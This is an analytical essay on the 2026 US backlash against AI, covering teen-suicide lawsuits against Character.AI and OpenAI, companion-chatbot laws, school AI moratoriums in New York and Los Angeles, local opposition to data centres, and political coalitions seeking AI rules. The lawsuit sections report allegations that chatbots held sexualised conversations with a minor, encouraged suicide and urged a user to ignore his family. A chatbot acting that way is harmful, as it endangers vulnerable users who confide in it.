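Sewell Setzer, of Florida, was 14 when he died in February 2024. He had grown attached to a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character on Character.AI, an app where people talk to fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), she alleged that the chatbot had held sexualised conversations with him and encouraged him to take his own life. She accused Character.AI of negligent design and also argued for strict liability, which does not require proof that the company was careless.

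Garcia also sued Google. It had rehired Character.AI's founders in 2024 and licensed some of the company's technology in a $2.7 billion deal (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). Google replied that it had never designed or managed the app. Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protected what its chatbots wrote. In May 2025 a federal judge, Anne Conway, let most of the claims proceed and said she was not prepared at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as speech.

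The companies agreed on 7 January 2026 to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas. They did not disclose the terms or admit liability. The court dismissed Garcia's case but gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or ask to reopen it, and neither side appears to have reopened it. No jury decided whether the chatbot had contributed to Setzer's death.

### Adam Raine and OpenAI

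Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork and later told it about his suicidal thoughts. He died in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August for wrongful death, negligence and selling a defective product. They alleged that OpenAI's systems had detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them, because the company put engagement ahead of safety (Fortune, 2025). They also pointed out that OpenAI already blocked requests for copyrighted material (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025).

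OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Raine's death. In its answer to the court that November, it said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described suicidal thoughts for years before he used it (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025)). The company also blamed his "misuse" of the product and noted that its terms prohibited asking for advice about self-harm, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. OpenAI complained in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the family had quoted selectively from his chats.

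Both accounts could be partly true, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline a hundred times and still give a dangerous reply. Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts make it harder to show that ChatGPT caused his death, but they do not excuse the design, because a product used by hundreds of millions of people will have some users who are at risk.

The case does not appear to have gone to trial yet. California's courts have combined it with similar suits over GPT-4o, the model Raine used, according to Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*. On 4 August 2026, a San Francisco judge approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers (MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026)).

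The number of plaintiffs suing OpenAI is growing. Florida sued in June, and *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes 13 more complaints filed over two days in October, eight of them by state attorneys general. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling parents that its products were safe when they were not. One of the private suits concerns the death of a 15-year-old, and a parent quoted by Tech Justice Law (2026) said that because OpenAI may talk to children, "I can no longer talk to mine".

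### From testimony to law

On 16 September 2025, Garcia testified before a Senate subcommittee, along with Adam's father, Matthew Raine, and a mother from Texas who did not give her name. Raine asked OpenAI to guarantee that ChatGPT was safe or withdraw GPT-4o. A safe enough product would have met his demand, so it was not absolutist.

Legislators in several states were already working on laws for companion chatbots, which are designed to act as a friend or partner. New York and California regulated them first, and Washington and Oregon passed similar laws in 2026.

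| Measure | Main provisions | Status |
|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law | Companies must respond to signs of suicidal thinking, for example by referring users to a crisis line, and remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a person | In force since 5 November 2025 |
| California's SB 243 | Companies must have a suicide-prevention protocol, remind children to take breaks and try to prevent sexual content; injured users can sue | In force since 1 January 2026 |
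| California's AB 1064 | Would have kept companion chatbots from children if the chatbots could foreseeably encourage self-harm or certain other harms | Vetoed in October 2025 |
| GUARD Act (federal) | Would ban AI companions for under-18s and make chatbot companies verify users' ages | Introduced in October 2025; does not appear to have become law by early December 2026 |
| AI LEAD Act (federal) | Would let people sue AI developers under federal product liability law | Introduced in September 2025; does not appear to have become law by early December 2026 |

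The New York and California laws change how a chatbot must behave but let children keep using it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 1064, saying it might amount to a complete ban for minors. Politicians who disagree about other AI rules often agree on protecting children. When President Trump ordered officials in December 2025 to draft a federal law overriding state AI laws, he told them to leave child safety laws alone.

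The companies made some changes before the laws took effect. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the Raines sued. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) describes safety notifications that parents can now receive about their teenager's use. The company withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended chats and would check users' ages. The timing suggests that lawsuits and publicity influenced the companies at least as much as legislation did, though the companies could also anticipate the legislation.

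### How common serious harm is

Nobody knows how many young people chatbots have seriously harmed. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 per cent of its 800 million users, or 1.2 million people, discussed suicide with ChatGPT each week. The figure includes adults, and it measures how often people in distress turn to the chatbot, not how often the chatbot makes their distress worse. Distress is common among teenagers anyway. In a 2023 survey by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, one in five American high school students said they had seriously considered suicide in the past year.

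Nolan cites a July 2025 study by Common Sense Media, a non-profit that advises parents, which found that 72 per cent of American teenagers had tried AI companions and over half used them regularly. If teenagers who die by suicide use them as often as other teenagers do, more than half of those who die would be regular users even if the chatbots had no effect. Similarly, some children would show signs of autism soon after a vaccination that did not cause it.

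The chatbot cases rest on better evidence than most claims of vaccine injury. Parents who blamed a vaccine usually had little evidence except timing, whereas a court can read what a chatbot wrote and ask whether a safer design would have produced a different answer. A single transcript can show that a safeguard failed but not how often such failures happen, and some families may never find the conversations. No study on the scale of those that cleared the MMR vaccine appears to have established whether chatbot use raises or lowers the risk of suicide among teenagers.

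The evidence of benefits is also limited. Ryan McBain and colleagues surveyed 1,058 Americans aged 12 to 21 in 2025. About 13 per cent had asked a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry or nervous, and 93 per cent of those said the advice had helped. In an earlier survey of 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, 30 said it had halted their suicidal thoughts. These students were adults who had chosen to use the app and were judging its effect on themselves, so the survey cannot establish how many lives it saved. But it is a reason to ask what lonely teenagers would do if a company suddenly cut them off. The families' own lawyers raised that worry when Character.AI announced its age limit.

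### New York and Los Angeles

On 2 September 2026 New York City announced a one-year moratorium on generative AI tools for pupils up to eighth grade, when most are 13 or 14. It covers nearly 600,000 children, about two-thirds of those in the city's public schools, according to *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026). The city banned companion chatbots for every age group. Up to 50,000 older pupils can try five approved tools under a teacher's supervision, including a maths coach for at most 20 minutes a week. The city made exceptions for pupils with disabilities, those learning English and those on career courses such as computer science.

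Teachers may still use AI to plan lessons, but not to grade work or counsel a student in crisis (Hidalgo, 2026, *NYC’s DOE AI Ban?*). The policy also allows no individual screen time of any kind before third grade, and the city recommends daily limits of 30 minutes for grades three to five and 45 minutes for grades six to eight. A panel that includes parents, teachers and students will recommend what to do after the year ends.

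The parents had asked for more. *Please enact a two-year moratorium on the use of generative AI*, a petition from Leonie Haimson, also sought a halt to new contracts for AI products. Haimson was an experienced campaigner who had helped to shut down inBloom, a national database of student records, in 2014. The city's first guidelines, issued in March 2026, restricted nothing, according to Hidalgo. In April protesters took the petition, with more than 2,200 signatures, to City Hall (Bamberger, *NYC parents tell Mayor Mamdani*). In June, 29 of the 51 City Council members called for an immediate pause, in a letter that education advocates had helped to draft, ArcaMax reported. Because the mayor controls the schools, campaigners had one official to persuade.

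Los Angeles restricted AI for students of all ages, but with less public debate. *LAUSD students barred from AI use* (Dale, 2026) reports that the decision surprised parents and even the school board. Students aged 13 and over could previously use approved tools after completing a course on digital citizenship (Merod, 2026, *LAUSD restricts all students from using AI tools*). The restriction lasts for the 2026–27 school year, while a committee prepares new rules. In October, LAist's *Should LAUSD restrict generative AI?* (2026) described a mixed response from experts and students.

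Some evidence supports treating ordinary chatbots differently from supervised tutoring tools. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested both with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. Those who practised maths with an ordinary chatbot scored 48 per cent higher during practice than students without one, but 17 per cent lower in a later unaided exam. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores by 127 per cent and largely avoided the later loss. New York's small pilots are consistent with these results. The study is weak evidence about children of seven or eight, whom the moratorium also covers.

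Students can still use AI on their own devices at home, as Ross (2026) points out in *What Do the NYC and LAUSD AI Moratoriums Mean for the Future*, so neither city's policy would have kept Setzer or Raine away from a chatbot. The lawsuits and the school campaigns both arise from concern for children, but they seek different remedies.

### Phones, social media and AI

Much of the school campaign began before chatbots were the issue. Schools Beyond Screens, a group of Los Angeles parents and teachers, won limits on screen time in June, before the district blocked AI. Its founder, Lila Byock, welcomed the blocks in both cities as a way to free schools "from corporate influence" (Sunil, 2026, *Los Angeles school district restricts generative AI access for all students*). *The Backlash Against Too Much Tech in Schools is Good for Democracy* (Fernandez, 2026), a sympathetic account, lists phone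 bans among the movement's victories and describes parents' anger at companies that collect pupils' data and at schools that monitor pupils with cameras and tracking software.

The lawsuits also follow earlier cases against social media companies. In March 2026, state courts in New Mexico and California found such companies liable for harm to minors, according to Bloomberg Law's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026). Meta reached a settlement with state attorneys general in August. Bernard and Hendrix note that the states now similarly accuse OpenAI of designing products to keep children engaged and collecting their data without proper consent. New York state senator Jabari Brisport welcomed the moratorium because the response to social media and smartphones had come too late, according to the NYC Mayor's Office.

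Some of the objections are specific to AI, because a chatbot can write a pupil's essay rather than just distract from it as a phone does. Another state senator, Robert Jackson, said there was "something sacred in the struggle to understand". Someone who believes that would object to AI homework help even if it were free, private and safe. The campaign therefore includes a moral objection to AI, though most of its demands would also apply to other classroom technology.

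This history could help the campaign last. Parents' groups can work on phones or privacy when AI is out of the news, much as anti-abortion groups turned to other work when the stem cell dispute was quiet. New York's one-year limit also guarantees another decision in 2027. But parents tend to lose interest when their children leave school, and groups that took up AI after working on phones could later leave it for another issue.

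### Whether age limits would be enough

Age limits would probably satisfy many parents who mainly fear companion chatbots, as Britain's conscience clause satisfied many opponents of compulsory vaccination. But an age limit also applies to teenagers whose parents approve of their using chatbots, whereas the conscience clause exempted objectors and changed nothing for anyone else. To enforce an age limit, a company has to estimate or check every user's age, possibly by asking for identity documents. Parents who joined the campaign to stop companies collecting data may find that hard to accept.

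A closer equivalent would be a right for families or schools to refuse AI. That right may be hard to exercise when companies build AI into products people already use. In November 2026 Google said that schools could not use its search engine unless they opted in to AI, and the Los Angeles district was considering how to respond (Yu, 2026, *How will LAUSD respond to Google's AI mandate?*). Such a condition imposes AI on schools through a product they had already chosen, and gives parents' groups a new grievance that an age limit on companion chatbots would not remove.

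Age limits would also not protect adults. The family of a 23-year-old graduate student in Texas is among those suing OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to ignore them before he died by suicide, and they have no reason to seek protection only for children. But legislators who find it easy to vote for a children's safety bill may be less willing to restrict what adults can use.

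## Data centres: opposition with a place to gather

Data centres give parents who object to a chatbot a physical place to protest, unlike a conversation on their child's phone. A company that wants to build one usually needs a permit, a power connection and a water supply, so Americans who wanted to stop these buildings in 2026 had many officials to lobby. In dozens of towns, they could also vote on the question themselves.

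### Land, power, water and noise

An AI data centre is one or more warehouse-sized buildings full of processors that train AI models and answer users' requests. The processors turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so cooling equipment has to run day and night. Some cooling systems evaporate water, while others use less water but more electricity. Neighbours hear the fans and the diesel generators that companies keep for power cuts.

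In November 2026, voters in Grove City, Ohio, passed a measure that requires voter approval for any development that would use more than 50 acres of land, 20 megawatts of electricity or 500,000 gallons of water a day (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot*). Twenty megawatts would supply roughly 16,000 American homes. The largest planned data centres need at least 50 times as much, about the output of a nuclear reactor.

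A utility may have to build new lines and power stations to serve a customer of that size. Unless regulators make the customer pay, the cost ends up on everyone's bills. During a dispute in Wake County, North Carolina, Lorraine McAvoy said of such costs, "It doesn't go to the developer" (Fortune, 2026). A large customer can also lower other people's bills by sharing the cost of the existing grid, so the effect depends on the terms each utility agrees.

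### What opponents told Gallup

Gallup first asked about local data centres in March 2026. Jones reports that 71 per cent of Americans opposed building one in their area, 48 per cent strongly, while only 7 per cent were strongly in favour. In the same survey, 53 per cent opposed a local nuclear plant when asked a question with parallel wording. Opposition to a local nuclear plant has not exceeded 63 per cent since Gallup began asking about it in 2001.

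Majorities of every major demographic group and party were opposed, though strong opposition was more common among Democrats (56 per cent) than Republicans (39 per cent). A University of Massachusetts survey of 1,000 adults in August found slightly less opposition overall, at 65 per cent, with 52 per cent of Republicans opposed (Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026)).

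In April Gallup asked people to explain their view in their own words. Half of the opponents mentioned the resources data centres use, with 18 per cent naming water and 18 per cent energy. About one in five mentioned the quality of local life, such as traffic or better uses for the land, and a similar share mentioned higher bills or other costs. Sixteen per cent mentioned pollution, including noise. Most of the remaining answers were objections to AI itself.

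Data centres are less popular than reactors, and a likely reason is that neighbours see little benefit from living near one, because a chatbot works just as well when the computers are a thousand miles away. Dread cannot explain the difference. People who dread a reactor imagine a meltdown, but hardly anyone who objects to a data centre seems to fear a catastrophe there.

### The case for building them

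Supporters think data centres benefit the people who live near them. In Gallup's April survey, 55 per cent of those who favoured a local data centre mentioned jobs and 13 per cent mentioned tax revenue. Fortune (2025) reported the argument that the projects bring overdue growth to stagnant regions, and a supporter quoted in OPB's *Data centers are expensive, unpopular* (2026) said rural areas that are losing people need them. President Trump wrote in August that communities should refuse data centres only if they want to be "backwards and poor", according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026).

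The tax argument for data centres is stronger than the jobs argument. Construction employs many people for a year or two, but a finished data centre needs few staff for its size. It can, however, pay a great deal of property tax. Loudoun County in Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster, has used this money to cut the tax rate for homeowners. A community gains much less if its state has waived the tax. Texas forgoes more than $1 billion a year through its tax break for data centres, according to Fortune (2026).

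Supporters also appeal to the national interest. American companies need more computing power to develop and run AI, and Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026) suggests that the opposition could slow the country in its race for AI supremacy. If every town refuses, the country loses something that most of those towns may want. That is a good reason for some town to accept a data centre, but it does not show why any particular town should, or what the company should pay it.

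### Ypsilanti, Michigan

The University of Michigan and Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, want to build a $1.2 billion computing centre in Ypsilanti. *Elected Officials Are Facing a Reckoning Over Their Collusion with Big AI*, an In These Times article co-written by Stephanie Jordan, one of the campaigners, gives the residents' side of the dispute.

By the summer of 2026, residents had been objecting for about two years. They worried about pollution and about living beside a weapons facility that an enemy might attack. In September 2025, several protesters were detained for trespassing at the university's open house about the project. Six were banned from campus, including one dressed as a robot. On 8 August 2026, more than 100 people gathered at North Hydro Park, beside the proposed site.

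Local officials then took the residents' side. A state university in Michigan does not need a township's zoning approval, so they could not easily refuse the building. Instead, they tried to restrict its electricity and water. On 18 August the township's trustees voted unanimously for a six-month moratorium on large electrical infrastructure. The local water board said it would not provide water or sewerage to data centres for up to a year. In early September the city council gave preliminary approval to a 60-day moratorium of its own.

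The university confirmed that it would build anyway, near an elementary school. The residents have lost the main decision, though the temporary moratoriums may still delay the work.

Commercial developers are usually easier to stop because they need local consent. After the council in Festus, Missouri, approved an agreement for a $6 billion data centre on 360 acres, voters removed all four council members who were up for re-election. A residents' group then sued, alleging among other things that the council had broken the state's open-meetings law (Development Docket's *Data Centers Are Now a Midterm Election Issue* (2026)). In Port Washington, Wisconsin, residents petitioned for a vote on data-centre tax incentives, and in April 2026, 66 per cent of voters supported requiring voter approval for large incentives (Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026)).

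### How many projects opponents have stopped

At least three organisations track opposition to data centres, and their totals differ because they count different things. Data Center Watch includes projects that opponents have only delayed (*Q1 2026*, 2026). TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives Data Center Watch's figures for the second quarter. Relae, a climate company, counts only projects stopped because of community opposition (Johnson, *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*, 2026). Heatmap News counts investment cancelled after sustained local opposition (*Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026*, 2026).

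| Tracker | Period in 2026 | What it counts | Projects | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | January to March | Blocked or delayed | At least 75 | About $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | April to June | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Relae | July to September | Stopped | 16 | $64 billion |
| Heatmap News | July to September | Cancelled | Not stated | About $130 billion |
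| Heatmap News | January to September | Cancelled | Not stated | At least $260 billion |

Data Center Watch has the fullest count of projects, at up to 120 in the first half of the year, though some may appear in both quarters. Heatmap News probably has the best estimate of the money involved, but thinks its total is too low because only about 60 per cent of projects disclose their cost. It also found that about half of the projects that faced local backlash in 2026 were cancelled.

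None of these figures measures how much less computing power the country will have, because developers can build elsewhere. Developers also sometimes drop a project because they cannot find electricity or customers, and opponents take the credit. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that local governments formally denied seven of the 16 projects on Relae's list and ruled out four through zoning bans, while developers withdrew the other five. The 11 official refusals are better evidence of the opponents' influence than the five withdrawals.

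Fortune reported that the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 three months later. They now operate in 49 states. Politicians also began to restrict data centres before anyone had proposed one. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) reports that Maine came within one House vote of a statewide ban and that New York's governor announced a statewide moratorium on the largest new centres.

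### The ballot measures of November 2026

On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, and opponents of development won 40 of them. Voters passed 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres, and defeated 13 that would have helped developers or expressed support. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a new review requirement for large developments. Ohio had 21 of the measures (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*).

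| Measures that passed | Number |
|---|---|
| Full bans | 5 |
| Partial bans, including bans on large data centres only | 12 |
| Six-month moratoriums | 3 |
| New zoning rules | 2 |
| Voter approval for large projects | 2 |
| Financial guarantees from developers | 1 |
| Non-binding statements of opposition | 2 |

Opponents won 40 of the 41 votes, but this does not mean that 98 per cent of American towns would vote the same way. Many measures reached the ballot because residents were already angry enough to collect signatures. Towns that welcomed a data centre, or had never been offered one, had little reason to hold a vote.

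### Whether voters punished supporters of AI

Democrats won both houses of Congress on the same day, and many commentators said data centres were part of the reason. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews, a doctor, defeated the Republican senator Darline Graham after running advertisements that called the senator "Data Center Darline". Two super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections, had spent $4.8 million supporting Graham. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes this spending as the AI industry's biggest bet on a competitive race.

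Democrats also took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans while promising to be tough on data centres (PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026)). Governor Greg Abbott of Texas had called his state "the epicenter of AI development", but during the campaign he ordered a temporary halt to about 1,800 projects, according to McDowell News' *Data center politics*. He still lost to Gina Hinojosa, who had demanded a moratorium before his order.

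The results of candidates backed by AI money are weak evidence of how voters feel about AI. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats, and most of the Republicans they backed in the closest races lost. But this was true of both rival networks, one of which wants light regulation and the other stronger safeguards. If voters had been punishing candidates friendly to the AI industry, those backed by the network that wants stronger safeguards should have done better. The simplest explanation for the losses is that it was a bad year for Republicans. The network that wants light regulation also spent most of its general-election money on safe seats, where wins are little guide to voters' views on AI.

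Newsweek made a more direct claim. It scored every member of Congress from 1 (AI sceptic) to 5 (AI booster) and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time of publication were boosters. This means little unless we know what share of the Republicans who won were also boosters. If four in five House Republicans were boosters, a random 15 would include at least 13 boosters about 40 per cent of the time. If only half were, that would happen less than once in 200 random picks. Newsweek does not give the share, but Republicans in Congress averaged 3.64 on data centres, so support was probably common among the winners too. A fair test would compare boosters with sceptics in equally competitive districts.

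Newsweek reports that two of the five defeated Republican senators were boosters, "or 60 percent", but two out of five is 40 per cent. The figure reaches 60 only if Graham counts as a third booster, and Newsweek mentions her for the donations she received, not for her score. Of the two boosters it names, only Jon Husted of Ohio was a senator. The other, Ashley Hinson of Iowa, was a member of the House running for an open Senate seat.

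Better evidence comes from Humans First, a conservative group that campaigns for AI safety, which compared 1,540 counties in 16 states. Fox News' *Red counties with data center projects swung away from GOP in midterms* (2026) reports that counties with large data centres moved 2.2 percentage points further towards the Democrats than other counties in the same states. The pattern held in 14 of the 16 states. In strongly Republican counties where a project was only proposed, the gap was 1.1 points after the group allowed for past voting, population and race. In strongly Republican counties that already had large centres, the Republican vote fell but the Democratic vote did not change significantly, so some Republicans may have stayed at home.

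An advocacy group with a stake in the answer produced these figures, and it cautioned that they do not prove data centres caused the shift. Developers choose counties with good power lines and cheap land near cities, and those counties may have been changing politically for other reasons. An effect of one or two points, if real, could decide a close race but could not produce a national landslide. In *The Data Center Revolt Foretold the Election Results*, Garofalo (2026), who sympathises with the opponents, lists high prices, the war in Iran and the usual midterm swing against the president's party as reasons to expect a Democratic victory anyway.

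Poll results seem to conflict on how much the issue mattered to voters. *Is AI on defense after the midterms?* (Mathis, 2026) reports that 56 per cent of voters in exit polls called data centres a major factor in their vote for Congress. But the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan found that AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1 per cent (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). Both can be right if voters in the exit polls could call several issues major while Buchanan's respondents had to pick one. Few people would have voted on data centres alone, but many seem to have held them against a candidate they already had reasons to reject.

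### Self-interest or moral conviction

Most of the reasons people give concern their own water, bills and surroundings. A Reuters/Ipsos survey cited by Brookings found that 77 per cent worried about their electricity rates and only 14 per cent were willing to live near a data centre. A resident of Hood County, Texas, promised her vote to any candidate, "red or blue", who opposed data centres. She complained that soundproof walls had not made a nearby facility any quieter (IBTimes UK's *Republican Voters Warn They Will Flip Democrat Over Data Centres* (2026)), so her grievance might have ended if the walls had worked.

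But self-interest does not explain all of the opposition. The Reuters/Ipsos survey question did not mention respondents' own area, and 64 per cent still did not think it was good to build data centres rapidly. In Gallup's survey, people who worried about the environment were 26 points more likely to oppose a local data centre than those who did not. For worry about the cost and supply of energy, the difference was only 8 points. If opponents were thinking only of their bills, one would expect the difference to be larger for energy than for the environment.

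Many opponents also complain of unfairness. Larry Huynh, a Democratic consultant, told Newsweek that developers got tax breaks while voters paid more for electricity. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) connects the votes to a fight that Black environmental organisers have waged for years. The claim that a company should not take the profit and leave its neighbours with the costs is a moral one. But a developer could meet it by paying those costs, whereas payment would not answer the claim that an embryo is a person.

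The restrictions people support are mostly conditional too. Only five of the measures that passed were full bans, and even a town that bans data centres may not mind if the next town builds one. Trapnell reports that in an October poll, 71 per cent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new construction. After Three Mile Island, most Americans likewise wanted to pause reactor building rather than end nuclear power. No pollster appears to have asked opponents whether they would prohibit data centres however great the benefits, so the share of absolutists is unknown, though it is probably much smaller than for GM food.

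### From local disputes to a wider campaign

The reactor disputes at Wyhl and Seabrook also began with practical complaints, and broadened when residents met activists who objected to nuclear power anywhere. Something similar is happening with data centres. Campaigners held more than 40 protests across the country in August 2026, which In These Times describes as a single effort against "Big Tech". Residents in Ypsilanti were defending a park, but the crowd there also chanted, "we don't want this data center here, we don't want it anywhere." Students in New Jersey were angry about chatbots and the surveillance of immigrants.

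Opponents of data centres already have allies in both parties, which the reactor protesters took years to find. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, backed a national moratorium eight days after the election, and several leading House Democrats have called for one too. Opponents have also had the kind of partial success that helped sustain the German anti-nuclear movement.

Data centres are less likely than reactors to provoke a lasting movement. Companies can build them faster, so a local group has less time to form friendships and broaden its aims before the dispute is over. Companies can also remove many grievances by paying for new power lines, using less water or choosing emptier land. Mathis cites a prediction that the largest companies could shift to states with fewer restrictions. If they do, many groups will have won what they wanted and have no reason to continue.

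Groups that keep campaigning after they win are the most likely to last. In June 2026 voters in Monterey Park, a city of 60,000 near Los Angeles, approved a permanent ban on data centres. *California city on track to pass ballot measure banning data centers* (Baustin, 2026) reports that the organisers hoped to persuade other cities to do the same.

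## Who is likely to support and who to oppose AI restrictions

The people now campaigning for national AI rules include socialists, evangelical pastors, actors and former AI researchers, and they have to agree on what the rules should forbid. That is harder than keeping a data centre out of a town, where neighbours only have to agree about one building. The campaigners' best-funded opponents are investors and executives in the AI industry, although some of the industry's leaders have asked for limits themselves.

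### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The broadest alliance so far has formed around *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI, published the text in March 2026 and dates it to late January in New Orleans. The declaration contains 33 principles, according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026).

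The most far-reaching principle would prohibit developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and strong public support for it. Other principles would require companies to build off switches into powerful systems, label AI content that people could mistake for human work, and test chatbots before release to see whether they increase suicidal thoughts. Executives could face criminal penalties for catastrophic harm.

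Most of these demands are conditional. Even the prohibition on superintelligence would end once scientists and the public were satisfied, so a person can support it without being an absolutist. The declaration comes closer to an absolute objection when it calls human control "non-negotiable" and rules out legal personhood for AI.

By early December 2026, 908 people and 313 organisations had signed. The organisations include two large unions, the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, as well as the Congress of Christian Leaders, the Institute for Family Studies, the parents' group Parents RISE! and the AI safety groups PauseAI and ControlAI. The total overstates how many large organisations are involved, because the list includes many small companies and repeats several names. But the unions and religious bodies already have members and money, so they could become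 the host organisations that a campaign against AI has partly lacked so far.

Signatories also agree only with the "spirit" of the principles, so signing does not commit them to a particular law. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest US union federation, added a statement that work must be central to any AI policy. It asked for wider collective bargaining and copyright protection, and warned against accepting AI adoption as inevitable. Another signatory, the Project Liberty Institute, said the provisions on liability and competition would need more work.

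The declaration does not mention data centres, copyright or China. Its only restriction on weapons is to rule out AI that can control weapons of mass destruction. Signatories would probably have disagreed about several of these subjects, so leaving them out made the alliance easier to form but postponed the arguments.

The institute also commissioned a survey of 1,004 likely voters in February, described in *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (2026). Eighty per cent preferred a future in which humans stay in charge of AI, and 10 per cent preferred fast development with few rules. Majorities of both Kamala Harris voters (89 per cent) and Donald Trump voters (73 per cent) chose the first option. However, that option combined human control with privacy, child protection and company accountability, so the result does not show which of these goals voters would give up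 for the benefits of faster AI.

### Sanders, Bannon and the question of China

On 15 September 2026, Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, spoke at the institute's Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. Other speakers included Jacob Coxon, who had left Anthropic over safety fears; the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco; the president of the National Association of Evangelicals; and Megan Garcia, who had sued Character.AI over her son's death (Curi, 2026, *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI*).

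Sanders and Bannon both accused a few rich companies of making decisions that belong to the public, but they wanted different rules. Sanders asked Trump to negotiate a treaty with China's president, Xi Jinping, to pause the development of advanced AI. Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips and technology before turning to regulation at home, as Curi (2026) reports in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*. The threat of a cut-off could be used to get China to negotiate, but China would have little reason to sign a treaty if it expected the United States to use the pause to keep it behind, which is Bannon's aim.

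Alliances of left and right have often found it easier to block a measure than to write a rule. The Catholic Church and some supporters of abortion rights both opposed California's stem cell measure in 2004, without having to agree on an alternative. Opponents of AI companies had the same advantage when senators rejected a ten-year ban on AI regulation by the states, because a senator could vote that way to protect children, workers or the rights of states. The vote was 99 to 1, according to JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025).

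The coalition behind Germany's embryo law is a partial exception, but its members had to agree on only one practice, while most of the declaration's principles cover much more.

### Guardrails Action and the demand for commitments

In October 2026, Guardrails Action sent candidates a letter threatening "active, mobilized opposition" to any who did not commit to safety regulations (Gold 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*). On the same day, a super PAC called Guardrails Alliance announced that it would spend $1.2 million against two Republicans and one Democrat whom the AI industry had supported (Curi 2026, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*).

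Guardrails Alliance's *Who we are* describes a "big tent" of union members, parents, AI safety researchers and progressives. It says the group does not oppose technology and thinks AI could benefit people. This coalition is narrower than the one behind the declaration, since the page does not mention churches or conservatives. Progressive organisers also want things that many conservatives would reject. In These Times' *Big Tech’s Millions Backfired in the Midterms*, by two leaders of Make the Road Action, calls for a jobs guarantee and a tax on AI companies. It also describes voters' anger at technology companies that help with immigration enforcement, which many of Bannon's followers support.

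Among conservatives, allies of Trump asked the government in May 2026 to test and approve "potentially dangerous" AI systems, according to WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of 'potentially dangerous' AI systems*. The two sides might therefore agree on a rule requiring testing before release, because it requires neither a tax nor a position on China.

### Leading the Future and its rivals

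Leading the Future is the largest political network representing the AI industry. Stan reports that it wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are among its biggest donors. By October 2026 it had raised more than $140 million.

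Investors have reason to prefer one national rule, since a start-up may struggle to comply with fifty different state laws. The network's critics reply that Congress has passed few AI rules, so overriding the states could leave companies with hardly any rules to follow. State attorneys general also warned that a broad federal ban on state AI laws would stop states from responding quickly to new dangers.

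The network's advertisements have often avoided mentioning AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes one that praised a Democrat in Utah because he "fought back against MAGA" and another that called a Republican in Texas a "MAGA warrior".

A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Built In's *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026* reports that two former members of Congress, Republican Chris Stewart and Democrat Brad Carson, founded the network. The two networks fought hardest over a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, while Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety,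 so the result was not a clear win for either network.

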